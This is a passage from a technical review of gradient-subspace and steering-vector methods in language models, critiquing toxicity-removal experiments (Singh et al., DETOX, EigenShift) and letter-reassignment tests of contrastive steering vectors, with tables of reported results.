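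Opposite effects in different contexts cancel in the averaged Jacobian, as they do in any average of gradients, whereas a gradient matrix would retain them. This cancellation suits Gurnee and colleagues, who are looking for dispositions that hold across contexts. But the gradients of individual prompts could occupy many dimensions even if the averaged Jacobian had a low rank.

Gurnee and colleagues define a "J-space" by sparsity, as the set of all weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, with nonnegative weights. They vary the number of vectors allowed. They do not claim that the J-lens vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so the vectors may span the entire hidden-state space.

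For example, the three coordinate axes and a fourth vector along (1, 1, 1) together span three-dimensional space. If each point may use only one of these vectors, the allowed set consists of four rays from the origin, and nearly every point lies outside it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes J-space as the space spanned by sparse combinations, but the ordinary linear span of the four rays is still the whole space. No single projector can separate the inside of a set like the four rays from the outside, so a share of activity in J-space isn't comparable with a captured fraction.

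The capacity limit in this work applies to hidden states rather than gradients. Gurnee and colleagues observe that only a fairly small number of J-lens vectors are strongly active at a time. Anthropic, whose Claude models they studied, also says J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations. A model could use few of these vectors at once and still be sensitive to changes along thousands of directions.

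Decomposing the averaged Jacobian also requires choosing how to measure changes in the final hidden state. The final normalisation layer multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so a large change in the hidden state can become a small change in the logits. Suppose one direction changes an entry by 10 and another changes a different entry by 1. The first direction then accounts for 99% of the total squared change. If the normalisation weights for those entries are 0.03 and 1, the changes become 0.3 and 1, and the first direction accounts for only 8%. A decomposition of the Jacobian between hidden states could therefore find an effect concentrated in a few directions that the normalisation weights largely remove before the output.

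### What determines the number of directions

At the last layer, the breadth of the behaviour limits how many dimensions the gradients can span. Gradients of the margins among three letters span at most two dimensions, and those among all 26 capital letters span at most 25. Gradients of a loss that covers many different words can span many more. Singh and colleagues chose the number of directions in their toxicity study, 1,024, rather than measuring it, so it is not evidence for this pattern.

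The number of layers in the computation has two opposing effects. For one prompt, more layers can make a few directions dominate. If each of 20 layers stretches one direction 20% more than the others, and these directions line up from layer to layer, the total stretch is about 38 times larger in that direction. Golden's results are consistent with this, since the stable rank of the detached Jacobian from the input to a given layer falls steadily with the layer's depth. Across prompts, however, a longer computation has more opportunity to depend on the context, so the dominant directions may differ more. Gao and colleagues measured gradient concentration at only one depth in each model, so their ranks do not show which effect is stronger for a fixed behaviour.

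If the aim is to cover every prompt well, adding more varied prompts can increase the number of directions needed but can't reduce it. Suppose the gradients for each of five prompt formats lie in an eight-dimensional subspace. Covering all five formats takes eight dimensions if the subspaces coincide and 40 if they are perpendicular to each other. Decomposing the gradients from only one format can't show which case holds.

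The threshold matters most when the singular values fall slowly. If each squared singular value is half the previous one, four directions capture 90% of the squared length and seven capture 99%. If the squared singular values are instead proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/4096, the first 48 directions capture half of the squared length, but it takes almost 1,700 to capture 90%. The stable rank of this second matrix is 8.9. The same gradients could seem to have about 9, 48 or 1,700 important directions, depending on which measure the researcher reports.

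## Removal experiments: projecting out a toxicity subspace

If a behaviour is sensitive to a few directions in the hidden state, researchers can remove those directions and see what the model generates. Singh and colleagues did this for toxic text in four language models. They point out that models sometimes produce insults even after harmless prompts, so filtering prompts isn't enough to prevent them.

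### The experiment

The prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of text openings with toxicity scores. Singh and colleagues chose 2,000 with scores above 0.5 and had each model continue them. As described earlier, they used a classifier and masking to pick out the toxic tokens, then built the projector P from the first 1,024 right singular vectors of those tokens' last-layer gradients. As the model generated text, they replaced the hidden state h with h − βPh at every token.

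They tested the result on the dataset's challenge set, whose prompts tend to trigger toxic continuations. They scored the continuations with Detoxify, a different classifier from the one used to build the method, which reduces the risk that the results only reflect the first classifier's quirks. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives each token of a text, so lower is better.

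The average toxicity score fell from 50.39% to 31.39% in Mistral-7B, from 39.29% to 25.94% in a fine-tuned version, Mistral-7B-SFT, and from 50.89% to 36.21% in GPT-J-6B. In GPT-2 Medium it barely changed, from 54.25% to 53.93%.

The three larger models became less fluent. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose from 7.71 to 9.19, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by 16%. In Mistral-7B-SFT, perplexity rose from 8.96 to 12.18, and the probability fell by 26%. Singh and colleagues' own measurements therefore contradict their conclusion that the method works "without increasing perplexity".

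They also ran seven standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and school science. Average accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, and in Mistral-7B it rose slightly, from 69.59% to 70.02%. Such tests usually check which of a few candidate answers the model gives the highest probability. A model can therefore give every candidate a lower probability without losing accuracy, so perplexity is the more sensitive measure of damage.

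Singh and colleagues don't report whether they kept the 2,000 prompts out of the challenge set. They also don't give separate results for harmless prompts, only a handful of examples, even though the problem with these prompts motivated the study.

### Strength, layer and timing

Singh and colleagues varied the strength β and the layer in Mistral-7B, using continuations of 10 tokens. Toxicity fell steadily as β increased. Perplexity stayed near its original value for small and moderate β, then rose steeply from about β = 0.7, so they chose β = 0.5.

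When they removed the subspace from one layer at a time, the effect was small at early and middle layers and largest at the last. They take this to mean that late layers govern the choice of token more directly. However, their method section describes computing gradients only at the last layer. If they used the same projector throughout, the comparison favoured the last layer, because a direction that matters to the output matrix may not matter 20 layers earlier. A fairer test would compute new gradients at each layer.

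The paper's main text and appendix also conflict on fluency in this experiment. According to the main text, perplexity stays below 10 at all layers and strengths, but the appendix describes a large loss of fluency when removal is strong at early and middle layers.

They then tried two variants on Mistral-7B. Removing the subspace more weakly at every layer from 15 to 31 gave a toxicity of 32.73% and a perplexity of 8.49. The other uses a simple classifier on the last-layer hidden state to predict whether the next token will be toxic, and removes the subspace, at a higher strength, only when the prediction is toxic. This gave a toxicity of 28.60% and a perplexity of 8.58, both lower than with removal at every token.

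That result is partly due to the classifier, which controls when the intervention is applied, while the subspace only determines what changes. Pairing the same classifier with a random subspace, or with a list of banned words, would show how much the gradients contribute. The classifier also seems to trigger fairly often on ordinary text, since perplexity on Wikipedia was still 11% higher than the unmodified model's.

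### DETOX and EigenShift

Singh and colleagues compared their method with two others that find directions without gradients of a behaviour loss. One of these, DETOX, comes from *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024), which calls it ProFS. The method takes 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and computes the difference between the hidden states in each pair. It then removes the component of these differences along the average non-toxic state, which mostly reflects common words and punctuation. A singular value decomposition of the result gives the toxic directions, two per layer for GPT-2 Medium and ten for larger models. Finally, the method edits the weights of the feedforward blocks, from a middle layer upwards, so that their outputs no longer have a component along these directions.

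Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) introduced EigenShift in *Redefining Experts*. EigenShift decomposes the output matrix W itself. For each right singular vector v, they compare the average of v·h for toxic and non-toxic examples. They select the vectors with the largest differences and multiply their singular values by a factor α below 1.

Each cell of this table gives toxicity in per cent, then perplexity, as Singh and colleagues measured them. "Removal" means their own method.

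| Model | Unmodified | Removal | DETOX | DETOX + removal | EigenShift | EigenShift + removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.39 / 7.71 | 31.39 / 9.19 | 34.78 / 8.94 | 29.68 / 9.23 | 34.60 / 11.60 | 28.30 / 11.69 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29 / 8.96 | 25.94 / 12.18 | 28.73 / 10.52 | 26.24 / 10.76 | 24.64 / 13.21 | 21.24 / 13.53 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.89 / 13.35 | 36.21 / 15.31 | 42.33 / 16.01 | 33.99 / 17.48 | 44.82 / 25.54 | 38.41 / 27.67 |
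| GPT-2 Medium | 54.25 / 30.01 | 53.93 / 30.16 | 24.49 / 33.46 | 24.61 / 34.19 | 54.90 / 30.02 | 54.06 / 30.39 |

Removal gives lower toxicity and lower perplexity than DETOX in GPT-J-6B. In the two Mistral models it gives lower toxicity but higher perplexity, and in GPT-2 Medium DETOX is far better. In the three larger models, adding removal to either method at a reduced strength of β = 0.2 lowered toxicity by a further 9% to 20% relative to that method alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that removal eliminates toxic components that DETOX misses. But they didn't try a stronger version of DETOX, so the extra reduction may come from intervening more.

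EigenShift is more closely related to removal than its description suggests. Let P now be the projector onto the singular vectors that EigenShift selects. Shrinking their singular values by α replaces W with W(I − (1 − α)P), so the new logits are

W(h − (1 − α)Ph).

This is the removal formula with β = 1 − α, so the two methods differ only in which directions they remove and how strongly. Comparing them could show whether gradients give better directions than activations.

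The edit strengths may not match. The main result of Shaik and colleagues for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model uses α = 0, which removes the chosen directions completely. Singh and colleagues used β = 0.5 for Mistral-7B. If they ran EigenShift with α = 0, its higher perplexity there may come from the strength of the edit rather than a worse choice of directions.

### The choice of 1,024 directions

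Singh and colleagues took the rank of 1,024 from EigenShift. Shaik and colleagues had tried several ranks on Llama, with α = 0:

| Directions removed | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.13% | 6.23 |
| 5 | 9.42% | 6.24 |
| 41 | 9.37% | 6.26 |
| 410 | 9.21% | 6.75 |
| 1,024 | 4.71% | 9.84 |

Toxicity hardly changes as the number of directions removed rises from 5 to 410, then halves at 1,024, where perplexity also jumps. Even the initial drop may have little to do with the directions, because shrinking five of them by a tenth gave 9.28%. The large drop at 1,024 may mean that toxicity depends on directions ranked between 411 and 1,024, or that removing a quarter of the space disturbs the model enough to lower many scores, including toxicity.

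Neither explanation justifies using the same rank for gradients. A singular value decomposition of G puts the most sensitive directions first, so if toxicity gradients are concentrated, a much smaller rank should produce most of the effect. Singh and colleagues don't show that their gradients are concentrated, because they report no singular values, captured fraction or results for other ranks. They also don't report how many toxic tokens they found. With fewer than 1,024 toxic tokens, the gradients couldn't determine all 1,024 directions.

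The rank also matters for GPT-2 Medium. There, 1,024 directions fill the model's whole space, so removal only shrinks the hidden state by a tenth. Singh and colleagues instead attribute the negligible result to the limited "representational capacity" of small models.

DETOX gives another reason to doubt the capacity explanation, because it shows that removing a few well-chosen directions can greatly reduce a small model's toxicity. In the same comparison, removing two directions per layer cut the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium from 54.25% to 24.49%. Uppaal and colleagues had earlier measured a similar fall, from 48.00% to 26.83%.

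Something about GPT-2 models could still make last-layer edits ineffective. EigenShift also failed on GPT-2 Medium, and Shaik and colleagues found only a small drop on the larger GPT-2 XL, from 8.80% to 8.01%. Rerunning the removal on GPT-2 Medium with 10 or 50 directions would help separate these explanations.

### Random subspaces as a control

Singh and colleagues didn't test a random subspace of the same rank, so we don't know how much of the reduction depends on the gradients. If P projected onto a random quarter of Mistral's space, Ph would equal h/4 on average, so with β = 0.5 every logit would shrink by about an eighth and also receive some random error. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the shrinkage alone lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.63. If a swear word is the most likely next token, as it often is in the challenge set, sampling would produce it less often. The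 shrinkage probably explains only a small part of the 19-point drop in Mistral-7B, but the random errors could explain more.

A damaged model can also score low on toxicity. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects the average non-toxic state, the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium fell to 9.91%, compared with 26.83% for the full method. But perplexity rose to 94.89, compared with 32.50, and the text became nonsense. A useful control would therefore compare random and gradient subspaces at the same perplexity as well as the same β.

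Controls of this kind are common in related work. Singh and colleagues cite *Amnesic Probing* (2020) for the distinction between directions that predict a behaviour and directions that cause it. That study compared removing information about a linguistic property with removing random directions. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns against relying on one random draw, because results vary so much between draws that a single one could support a false conclusion.

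Random directions can also affect a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a model along a random direction changed how often it wrote one type of story event by 6.6 percentage points. The direction under study changed this rate by another 18 to 24 points relative to the random one, so the random control did not account for its effect. The comparison is cleaner when the removed subspace has a small rank. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing up to five random directions had little effect except in the smallest model.

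### A concept or a vocabulary?

Removal at the last layer is equivalent to an edit of the output matrix, because

W(h − βPh) = [W(I − βP)]h.

The edit replaces each token's unembedding vector u with u − βPu and leaves everything before the output matrix unchanged. If earlier layers represent hostility, they still do so after the edit, until the model generates different text and that text becomes their input. Last-layer removal can therefore at most make the model less likely to express a concept, not erase the concept from the model.

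Removing the subspace can raise the odds of a swear word relative to a milder word, as well as lower them. Suppose the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors lies entirely inside the subspace. With β = 0.5, removal then halves the gap between their logits in every context. If the swear word is 2 logits ahead, it ends up 1 ahead, and the odds in its favour fall from about 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1. But if it is 8 logits behind, as it might be in an encyclopedia article, it ends up 4 behind, and its odds rise from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 55. The differences between real unembedding vectors lie only partly inside the subspace, so the effect should be milder. But removal tends to shrink logit gaps whichever word is ahead, which may explain much of the higher perplexity on Wikipedia.

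The last-layer formula also suggests that most of the 1,024 directions have little to do with toxic words. The gradient for a toxic token y is u_y − m, where m is the average unembedding vector weighted by the model's probabilities. If the toxic tokens came from a list of 100 distinct words, their unembedding vectors would span at most 100 dimensions. At least 924 of the directions would then have to come from m, which depends on all the words that could have come next, most of them ordinary. The actual list may be longer, but the selection rule favours a short list of strong words, because masking one token has to lower the score by at least 0.5.

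The published examples mostly look like changes of vocabulary. Given the opening "So, I'm starting to think she's full", the unmodified Mistral-7B continued with "of" and an expletive, and the toxicity score was 0.93. With the subspace removed, it wrote "of it", which is the same insult in politer words, and the score was 0.0006. After a prompt calling someone ignorant, the unmodified model swore at them, while the edited one wrote that it was not a fan of curse words. Shaik and colleagues give a similar example for EigenShift, in which the edited model describes a rape as an assault.

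In one example, the edit does change the subject. After a hostile question about "getting" something, the unmodified model mocked a face tattoo, while the edited model wrote about a job in the service industry. This doesn't require removing a concept either, since changing one word can change the words that follow.

Methods based on activations raise the same question. When Uppaal and colleagues listed the tokens closest to their singular vectors in GPT-2 Medium, the first two vectors corresponded mostly to swear words, the third to disclaimers and the fourth to politics. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) decomposed 128 vectors, chosen for their alignment with toxicity, that the same model's feedforward blocks write into the hidden state. Each of the first three singular vectors corresponded to a different set of toxic tokens. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) selects directions by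 their overlap with toxic words.

Simple vocabulary baselines would help settle the matter. *RealToxicityPrompts* tested a filter that sets the probability of listed words to zero, and a vocabulary shift that adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, with larger amounts for less toxic tokens. Singh and colleagues did not compare their method with either. If a word filter lowered toxicity as much at the same perplexity, the gradients would add little. Another test could use hostile text without offensive words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) classes *RealToxicityPrompts* as a test of explicit toxicity, so success on it may not extend to hostility in polite language.

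### The locality lemma and the generalisation argument

Singh and colleagues support their method with two theoretical results. According to the locality lemma, removal leaves the logits unchanged if the hidden state h is perpendicular to the subspace, because then Ph = 0 and h − βPh = h. The lemma holds for any projector, including a random one, so it gives no particular reason to use gradients.

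By the lemma, projecting out the subspace would have little effect on ordinary text if its hidden states were nearly perpendicular to the subspace. The perplexity results show that they are not close enough to perpendicular. If the hidden states for the Wikipedia text had been exactly perpendicular, Mistral-7B's perplexity would have stayed at exactly 7.71. Reporting the share of each state's squared length that lies in the subspace, separately for ordinary and toxic text, would test the assumption directly.

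Singh and colleagues also argue that the decomposition filters out noise, assuming that the gradients consist of a low-rank signal plus unstructured noise. Even under that assumption, the subspace would be stable only if there were a clear gap after the 1,024th singular value, which we can't check without the singular values.

The generalisation argument compares two families of edits. An edit to the hidden state replaces h with (I + A)h for some matrix A, which has the same effect as adding WA to the output matrix W. An arbitrary edit can add any matrix of the same shape as W. Because W has far more rows than columns, most arbitrary edits can't be written as WA, so edits to the hidden state form a smaller family. The smaller family has the same or lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Standard theorems then give a tighter upper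 limit on error with new data, provided both families fit the existing data equally well.

The mathematics is sound but has little bearing on the methods in the comparison. A tighter upper limit on error doesn't guarantee a lower error. EigenShift changes W to W(I − (1 − α)P), so it belongs to the smaller family, and the argument gives removal no advantage over it. DETOX edits matrices inside the feedforward blocks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

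### Related experiments

*Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) keeps a similar subspace instead of removing it. It decomposes gradients with respect to the keys and values, two sets of vectors that attention uses to pass information between positions, then keeps the dominant subspace and suppresses the rest while the model generates text. This tests whether the subspace is enough to support a capability, whereas removal tests whether a behaviour depends on it.

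*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) includes a control that would be useful for toxicity. Its ten-dimensional subspace comes from gradients on harmful prompts paired with refusals. These gradients might be concentrated only because refusals use similar wording, so the researchers compared groups of examples with matched refusal targets in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also repeated the analysis after subtracting the average gradient. Similar wording contributed to the concentration, but some of it remained after both controls. The equivalent for toxicity would be comparing gradients for the same swear words after hostile and harmless prompts.

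*HeadEdit* also changes the hidden state just before the output matrix. It rescales the component inside its subspace by an amount tuned on validation data.

A removal that has little effect can also mislead, because the subspace may still contain an influential direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) built a subspace from linear classifiers that detect different kinds of harmful content. Removing the whole subspace only slightly reduced the success of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), but steering along its leading direction reduced it greatly. This fits the earlier point that removal can only take away a component the hidden state already has.

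## Splitting experiments: which part of a steering vector does the work

Researchers can also use the projector to find which part of an added vector produces its effect. Gao and colleagues did this with steering vectors that seemed to change a model's judgments about social norms.

They built the vectors by contrastive activation addition (CAA) from multiple-choice questions in which A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". If adding one of these vectors makes the model choose C more often, the vector may have made the model more likely to judge the behaviour as expected, or only more likely to write the letter C. As long as C means "expected", a multiple-choice score can't distinguish between these explanations.

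### Reassigning the letters

Gao and colleagues kept each vector fixed and changed what the answer letters meant. For example, a vector might be built to move answers from "taboo" (A) to "expected" (C). If A is then changed to mean "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", a vector that acts on meanings should raise A relative to B, while one that acts on letters should still raise C relative to A.

Suppose the vector changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C by −1, 0 and +1, and that A now means "expected" and B now means "taboo". The letter-linked effect is the change for C minus the change for A, which is 1 − (−1) = 2. The meaning-linked effect is the change for "expected" minus the change for "taboo", which is −1 − 0 = −1. Under the original assignment, where C meant "expected" and A meant "taboo", both effects would have been 2.

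The test used pairs of contexts from NormBank that share a setting and a behaviour but have different labels, like the engineer and the chef cooking on a boat. Gao and colleagues built each vector from up to 2,048 pairs and tested it on up to 512 others, with no combination of setting and behaviour in both groups. They used the same four models as for the gradients and added 0.8 times the vector at the same place, just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They fixed all these choices before testing any reassignment. As controls, they also added five random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, and subtracted their effect.

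Three letters can carry three meanings in six ways. This table gives the average changes in log-probability differences.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Letter-linked effect | Meaning-linked effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
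| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The letter-linked effect is larger than the meaning-linked effect in all five reassignments. But the two measures overlap, because a vector that acts only on letters can have a nonzero meaning-linked effect in a particular reassignment. Averaging over the three reassignments that swap only two letters removes this overlap. In the example with changes of −1, 0 and +1, the meaning-linked effect is −2 when A and C swap meanings and +1 for each of the other two swaps, so the average is zero. Similarly, a vector that acts only on meanings has an average letter-linked effect of zero.

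The measured effects, averaged over the three swaps, are 3.63 for letters and 0.92 for meanings. Their sum, 4.55, is close to the original 4.63, so treating the two effects as additive seems reasonable. On that assumption, about 80% of the original gain came from the letters and 20% from the meanings.

### Letters or rows

In these tests A was always the first option and C the last, so the vectors might have acted on the position in the list rather than the letter. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six assignments with three sets of answer labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six orders of the rows, which gave 108 conditions. They counted X and 1 as equivalent to A, and so on. They left out conditions in which a model failed a simple comprehension test on the new labels.

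| Model | Meaning-linked effect | Letter-linked effect | Row-linked effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Letters matter more than rows in every model, with an average share of 80%. But this average hides a real difference between models, because the meaning-linked effect in Qwen is the largest of the three.

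Before steering, the models answered between 47% and 51% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 33% for guessing. This low accuracy doesn't seem to explain the result, because the letter-linked effect was also larger on average than the meaning-linked effect for the pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six assignments.

### How the letters get into the vector

When Gao and colleagues took the hidden states at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, the letter-linked effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. This effect is the change in the target letter's probability minus the change in the source letter's. Rescaling the new vector to the original vector's length did not restore it.

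A likely explanation is that the hidden states just before the answer already mostly determine which letter the model will write. If most of the positive examples lead to C and most of the negative ones to A, the average difference between their hidden states will include the difference between being about to write C and being about to write A. CAA doesn't separate this from a difference in judgment. The risk is at least as great in the usual form of CAA, described in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which takes the hidden states at the answer letter itself.

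Which effect is larger also depends on the layer's depth. With vectors of equal length, the meaning-linked effect was larger than the letter-linked one by 0.061 halfway through the layers. At three quarters of the depth, the letter-linked effect was larger by 0.236.

### The parts inside and outside the subspace

Gao and colleagues then split each vector using the dominant subspace of the letter-logit gradients. They added each part separately and measured the letter-linked effect over the five reassignments, again as a change in probability differences.

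| Model | Share of squared length inside | Effect of full vector | Effect of inside part | Effect of outside part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5% | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.5% | 0.161 | 0.167 | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 0.341 | 0.323 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 0.189 | 0.180 | −0.002 |
| Average | 15.4% | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.002 |

The inside part has 15.4% of the vector's squared length and keeps 96.3% of its letter-linked effect. The outside part has the other 84.6% of the squared length but keeps only 1.0% of the effect. In Llama, the inside part has a slightly larger effect than the full vector because the outside part has a weak opposite effect.

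The difference in length between the parts doesn't explain this. Stretching the outside part to the full vector's length raised its effect only to 0.003, while stretching the inside part raised its to 0.390. The choice of rank matters somewhat more. With a rank of 2 in every model, the inside part had an effect of 0.157 and the outside part 0.043.

We should expect some of this separation because Gao and colleagues chose a subspace that contains about 93% of the squared length of the validation gradients. To first order, the outside part of the vector can act only on the remaining 7%. If we scale the gradient and the steering vector to length one, the gradient's parts inside and outside the subspace have lengths of about 0.97 and 0.26, and the vector's parts have lengths of 0.39 and 0.92. Multiplying the matching lengths gives a maximum first-order effect of about 0.38 for the inside part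 and 0.24 for the outside part. The outside part could therefore have had a sizeable effect, but in these vectors it barely points along the remaining gradient.

Each CAA vector has 11% to 19% of its squared length in the subspace of directions that change the letter logits, whereas a randomly oriented vector would have between 0.1% and 0.45%. The choice of subspace also doesn't explain this large overlap, and Gao and colleagues didn't use gradients to build the vectors.

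Splitting the steering vector locates the effect within the hidden state at one layer and one token position. It doesn't show which earlier attention heads or feedforward blocks produce the component, or which later ones turn it into a letter. Gao and colleagues say they haven't identified a complete circuit.

### Random vectors inside the subspace

A vector doesn't push answers towards the intended letter just because it lies in the subspace. Gao and colleagues also tested random vectors inside the subspace, with the same length as the inside part. The random vectors had an average letter-linked effect of 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the inside part.

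That comparison makes the random vectors look weaker than they are. A random vector is as likely to point one way along an axis as the other, so pushes towards C and away from C tend to cancel in the average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answer probabilities before and after steering measures their strength better, because it is never negative and so opposite pushes can't cancel. It was 0.091 for the random vectors, 0.103 for the inside part, and 0.002 for random vectors outside the subspace.

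So almost any vector of this length inside the subspace changes the model's answers substantially, but its direction within the subspace determines which letter becomes more likely. The gradient decomposition finds the subspace but doesn't determine which direction to use within it. In these experiments, that direction came from CAA.

### Changing the labels to X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3

Gao and colleagues also tested the same vectors and subspace with other answer labels. The part inside the subspace kept 96.7% of the full vector's effect with A/B/C, 95.0% with X/Y/Z and 83.3% with 1/2/3.

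The effect itself shrank sharply, which these percentages don't show. For the full vector, it fell from 2.94 with the letters A to C to 1.45 with X to Z and 0.39 with digits. The paper describes these figures as changes in probability differences, but such a change can't exceed 2, so they are probably on the log-probability scale. The vectors therefore act mainly on the letters used to build them and have a smaller effect on other labels in the same order. Gao and colleagues caution that this is not evidence that the model represents an abstract idea such as "third option".

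The comparison is also uneven across models because it includes only the reassignments that a model interpreted correctly with all three sets of labels: five each for Qwen and Gemma, two for Llama and one for Mistral.

### Steering with the average gradient

If letter logits explain most of the gain, a vector designed to change those logits should do better than CAA. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the average gradient, rescaled to the length of the CAA vector, had a letter-linked effect of 0.417 over the five reassignments, compared with 0.215 for CAA. The first singular vector of the gradients had an effect of 0.398.

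An even simpler vector, the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two letters, gave 0.152, which is 71% of the effect of CAA. It comes from the output matrix, without any prompts about social norms.

The average gradient has a cosine of 0.33 with the full CAA vector but 0.85 with its inside part. This fits the result of the split, since CAA seems to combine something close to the average gradient with a much longer component that hardly affects the letters.

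The average gradient's letter-linked effect exceeded its meaning-linked effect by 0.526. This gap is larger than the letter-linked effect itself, so the meaning-linked effect was negative. After the letters were reassigned, the average gradient moved answers away from the intended meaning on average. With only the original letters, it would probably have looked like the better method for changing a model's judgments, because a push towards C also counts as a push towards "expected". The behaviour loss was a difference between two letter logits, so the subspace shows what changes that difference, whether or not it measures the judgment a researcher cares about.

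### Reducing the effect of the letters

Deleting the inside part is not a good way to get a vector that acts on meanings. The remaining outside part had a meaning-linked effect of only 0.006, so the effect on letters was not masking a strong push towards the intended meaning.

Gao and colleagues got better results by changing how they built the vector. They made a CAA vector under each of the six letter assignments, averaged the six and restored the original length. Because each meaning appears under every letter equally often, the letter differences should largely cancel. The new vector reduced the advantage of letters over meanings in all four models, although a small advantage remained in Mistral. The gain under the original assignment fell from 4.62 to 1.26. When the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91. The letter tests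 used the same six assignments they had used to build the vector, so those tests don't show that the vector would work with an unfamiliar format.

Even when a vector pushes a model towards the word "expected", the model's judgment may not have changed. Gao and colleagues made another vector from short prompts that contained only a label and no scenario. It gave a gain of 2.62 on the word answers, close to the 2.85 from CAA. Steering also didn't help the models tell apart the two contexts in a pair, such as the chef and the engineer. With the original vectors, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The same vector goes into both contexts, so it tends to make "expected" more likely for the engineer as well as the chef.

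### Other tasks and methods

Gao and colleagues repeated the reassignment test on two other datasets and with another steering method. The task in MNLI is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task in Social Chemistry 101 is to judge whether an action is bad, ok or good. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads instead of to the whole hidden state. This table shows the average of the three swaps for each test, as above.

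| Method and dataset | Letter-linked effect | Meaning-linked effect | Share due to meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, NormBank | 3.63 | 0.92 | 20% |
| ITI, NormBank | 6.65 | 0.43 | 6% |
| CAA, MNLI | 2.64 | 1.61 | 38% |
| CAA, Social Chemistry 101 | 0.036 | 0.140 | 79% |

The Social Chemistry effects are changes in probability and the others are changes in log-probability, so only the shares are comparable. The ITI figures exclude Llama, where ITI produced no gain even with the original letters. On MNLI, Qwen again differed from the other models. Its meaning-linked effect was larger than its letter-linked effect in all five reassignments.

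The reversal on Social Chemistry 101 shows that CAA vectors don't always act mainly on letters. But the reversal may come more from the choice of layer than from the task. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma, Gao and colleagues used layers about halfway through the model on this dataset, and at that depth meanings outweighed letters on NormBank too. Running Social Chemistry 101 at three quarters of the depth would separate the two explanations. The subspace split is available only for NormBank, so we don't know whether the gradient subspace would also contain most of the effect on a task where meanings outweigh letters.

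### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Gao and colleagues also tested the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in two Llama-2 chat models. Three language models scored 918 written answers from 0 to 10 for the relevant behaviour. On a sample of 180 answers, their scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings.

The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both formats, though its effect on written answers was clear only in the 13-billion-parameter model. The refusal vector raised the log-probability difference between the multiple-choice answers by 3.76 in the larger model and 2.80 in the smaller one, but the average refusal score of written answers changed by −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made written answers more sycophantic by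 1.11 points.

The letters A and B probably don't explain the refusal result, because the vectors for hallucination and refusal kept 94% to 110% of their effect when the letters were exchanged. So a vector can pass the reassignment test and still not change the model's longer written answers. Steering strength differed between the two formats, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### DecodeShare: a split with a different subspace

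*DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also splits steering vectors, but its subspace comes from hidden states rather than gradients. They recorded a model's hidden states while it generated answers to several tasks, found the main directions of variation by principal component analysis, and kept those that carried at least 0.1% of the retained variation in every task. In Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 10, this gave 109 directions out of 4,096. Removing a smaller set of 48 lowered average accuracy on seven tasks by 19.5 percentage points, while removing 48 random directions made almost no difference.

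They then removed the subspace from steering vectors for three yes-or-no tasks. In BoolQ the model answers questions about a passage, in RTE it judges whether one text follows from another, and in SST-2 it judges whether a review is positive.

| Task | Share of squared length inside | Effect of full vector | Effect of outside part | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 16% | 0.0383 | 0.0312 | 81% |
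| RTE | 15% | 0.0173 | 0.0162 | 94% |
| SST-2 | 15% | 0.0099 | 0.0154 | 156% |

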